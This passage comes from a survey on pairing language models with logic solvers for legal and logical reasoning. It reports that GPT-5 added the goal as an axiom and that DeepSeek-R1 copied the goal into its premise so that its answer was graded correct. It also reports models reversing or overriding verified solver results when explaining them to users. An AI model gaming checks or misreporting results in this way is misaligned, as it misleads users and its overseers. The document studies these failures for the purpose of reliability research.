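  premise:  won_most(us, last_olympics)
  goal:     won_most(us, last_olympics)
```

GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't prove the goal. It added the goal as an axiom, then answered "uncertain" anyway. DeepSeek-R1 made the premise identical to the goal and answered "true". The reference answer is "true", so DeepSeek-R1 was marked correct despite its worse translation. The model used to detect bad translations missed that translation.

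When a system sends a finished program to Prolog or Z3, the solver can't add a rule during the derivation the way GPT-5 did, but it would still accept a premise like DeepSeek-R1's. Many systems also return failures to the model and let it rewrite the program, which gives it another chance to distort a rule. A record of the changes between attempts would let a reader check for such distortions.

### Checking a proof step by step

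*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) has a solver check one step at a time, because one bad rule can spoil a whole program. A model answers the question and writes a proof in which each step cites the premises or earlier steps it depends on. The system translates each step separately, and Prover9 tests whether the step follows from what it cites. If the model answered "uncertain", Prover9 then tries to settle the question using the premises and the steps that passed.

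The researchers tested this with five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. The table gives the percentage of the models' answers that were correct before Prover9 changed any.

| Test | All steps passed | Only some steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 87.4 | 78.5 |
| ProofWriter | 91.3 | 65.5 |
| ProverQA | 65.3 | 57.1 |

Passing every step is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, but not a guarantee. On ProverQA, whose problems take six to nine steps, more than a third of the answers with fully validated proofs were wrong. The models often wrote valid steps, stopped about halfway and answered "uncertain". Similarly, a proof can apply a general rule correctly at every step but never reach an exception to that rule.

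When Prover9 replaced an "uncertain" answer, it was right 326 times out of 378. This raised average accuracy on ProverQA from 65.0% to 78.8%. Of the 52 wrong replacements, 41 came from contradictory translations, from which Prover9 can prove anything. AWS's system tests for contradictions first, and doing the same here should catch many of these errors. None of the problems tested defeasible rules or arithmetic, so the method's value for statutes is unknown.

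### Reporting the result

After the solver finishes, a model often explains the result to the user, and the explanation may not match the result. Huang and Deng call this mismatch the narration gap. They gave five small open models a verified result and asked them to report it. With a neutral prompt, only four of 240 reports reversed the result, all of them from Llama 3.1 8B. Reversals were much more common when other text in the prompt disputed the result. Some replies repeated the solver's finding correctly and then gave the user the opposite conclusion.

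These were yes-or-no results about small formulas. An explanation of a rule text can mislead without reversing anything, for example by omitting the condition that a specialist must supervise the treatment. As a remedy, Huang and Deng propose having the program state the conclusion itself. Nair and colleagues' pipeline did this by using ordinary code to turn the solver's output into a baggage fee.

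### "Vehicle", "asleep" and "reasonable"

Even a careful translator can't give a rule an exact meaning that it doesn't have. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction can't settle the debatable cases, because someone must first decide whether the word applies. In a logic program, the rule might be:

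```
forbidden(X)  if vehicle(X) and in_park(X)
```

Before a solver can apply this rule to a toy car, someone has to decide whether to include the fact `vehicle(toy_car)`. Under the closed-world assumption, leaving it out permits the toy car, even if nobody has considered whether it counts as a vehicle.

Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that more detailed drafting could not eliminate it, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't fully decided what they want until they face one. Those who banned vehicles preferred a quiet park to one with cars, but may never have weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of electric toy cars. A fixed definition, such as "anything with wheels and a motor", would ban the toy cars before anyone had considered whether to allow them.

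Lawmakers also leave some words open deliberately. The law of negligence requires "reasonable care" because no list of precautions would suit every situation. In Hart's example, stopping to look for traffic is normally a minor delay, but it may do great harm if the driver is taking someone to the hospital who is bleeding to death.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the park rule would forbid mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. A program that tested only `asleep(X)` would fine the first man and release the second. If Fuller is right, translators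 have to consider a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear.

Courts face such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case about whether a chicken coop on wheels was a "vehicle" that needed pneumatic tires. The magistrates and the appeal judges disagreed, although they all knew what the word meant.

Supporters of formalization reply that such disputes are only part of the law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that much legal practice is determinate once the facts and their similarity to earlier cases are settled. This seems right for many tax questions, but the parties often dispute whether two cases are similar enough. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" resist formalization by design. It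 recommends code for areas such as tax and financial regulation, but not for constitutional interpretation.

A program can also leave the choice open. *XAI-LAW* (2026) does this for the difference between robbery and snatch theft, which depends on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body. Because there is no objective measure of this, the program allows several levels of attachment, and the solver returns a separate answer set for each. If a photograph shows a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, the user can rule out the levels that don't fit. A judge still has to choose among the rest, but can see how the choice affects the outcome.

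Language models can interpret an open term such as "reasonable" without a formal definition, but not reliably. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that better retrieval won't solve this, because no reference text defines the word for every situation. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), the strongest models' readings of disputed legal terms correlate somewhat with people's, but the models can still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions.

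### Whether correctness requires a solver

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems should include symbolic checks when three conditions hold: the constraints are strict and specifiable, checking an answer takes little work compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Their main argument concerns individual answers. Even if a model is right 99.9% of the time, users can't tell from that figure which answers are wrong, whereas a symbolic checker can test each one. Most of their evidence comes from Sudoku. One specialized neural network solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles that typically had fewer starting digits.

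The paper also presents the opposing case, which is that better models may learn to follow rules almost perfectly, that one model may be good enough at checking another, and that models can call a solver whenever they need one. Kong and colleagues answer that a model that follows rules almost perfectly still doesn't give certified answers, and that a model acting as judge can accept a wrong answer. Models with access to a solver sometimes fail to use it or override its result, so Kong and colleagues want the surrounding software to enforce the check.

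They would consider their position refuted if a purely neural system broke the constraints less than 1% of the time on a preregistered test with unfamiliar problems. Such a system still wouldn't certify any particular answer, so the test is about whether people need certification in practice. For many uses, an error rate well below 1% might be good enough.

The case for symbolic checks is weaker for rule texts than for Sudoku. Everyone agrees on the rules of Sudoku, so a completed grid that passes the check is correct, whereas a tax calculation that passes is correct only if the translated statute and facts are also correct. Checking also takes little effort only after someone has vetted the translation, and vetting could take more than a working week for a long document.

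The tax experiments give mixed evidence on whether symbolic tools help. GPT-4's large errors on SARA came from misreading the statutes, which a solver would not have fixed. But GPT-6 completed far more returns correctly when it wrote a program than when it worked directly.

A solver is therefore a better remedy than a second model when the first model interprets the rules correctly but makes mistakes in a long calculation. If the first model has overlooked an exception, the solver will derive the wrong answer with no sign of an error, whereas a second model that reads the full text might detect the omission.
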